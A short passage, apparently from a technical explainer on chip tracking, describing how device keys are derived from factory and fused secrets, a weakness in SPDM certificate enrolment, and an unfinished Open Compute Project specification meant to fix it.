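Here *u* is the secret from the factory and *e* is a random value that someone writes into the chip's fuses after it arrives. A thief who has only *u* can't calculate the key, which protects an honest buyer from the supply chain. In chip tracking, the buyer may write *e* and could keep a copy, so the registry would want to supervise that step or have the chip generate the value itself.

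Enrolment is also weak, because a certificate request in the current version of SPDM doesn't show which device sent it. The request contains a public key and is signed only with the matching private key, which shows that the sender has that key. An owner could generate a key on a laptop, and a registry that didn't check where it came from would certify it as a GPU's.

The Open Compute Project's solution has the device sign the whole request with an attestation key that already has a trusted certificate, and includes a fresh nonce from the registry. Engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA contributed to the specification, but it is unfinished, and the part on how a verifier learns which identity keys a device has is still blank.
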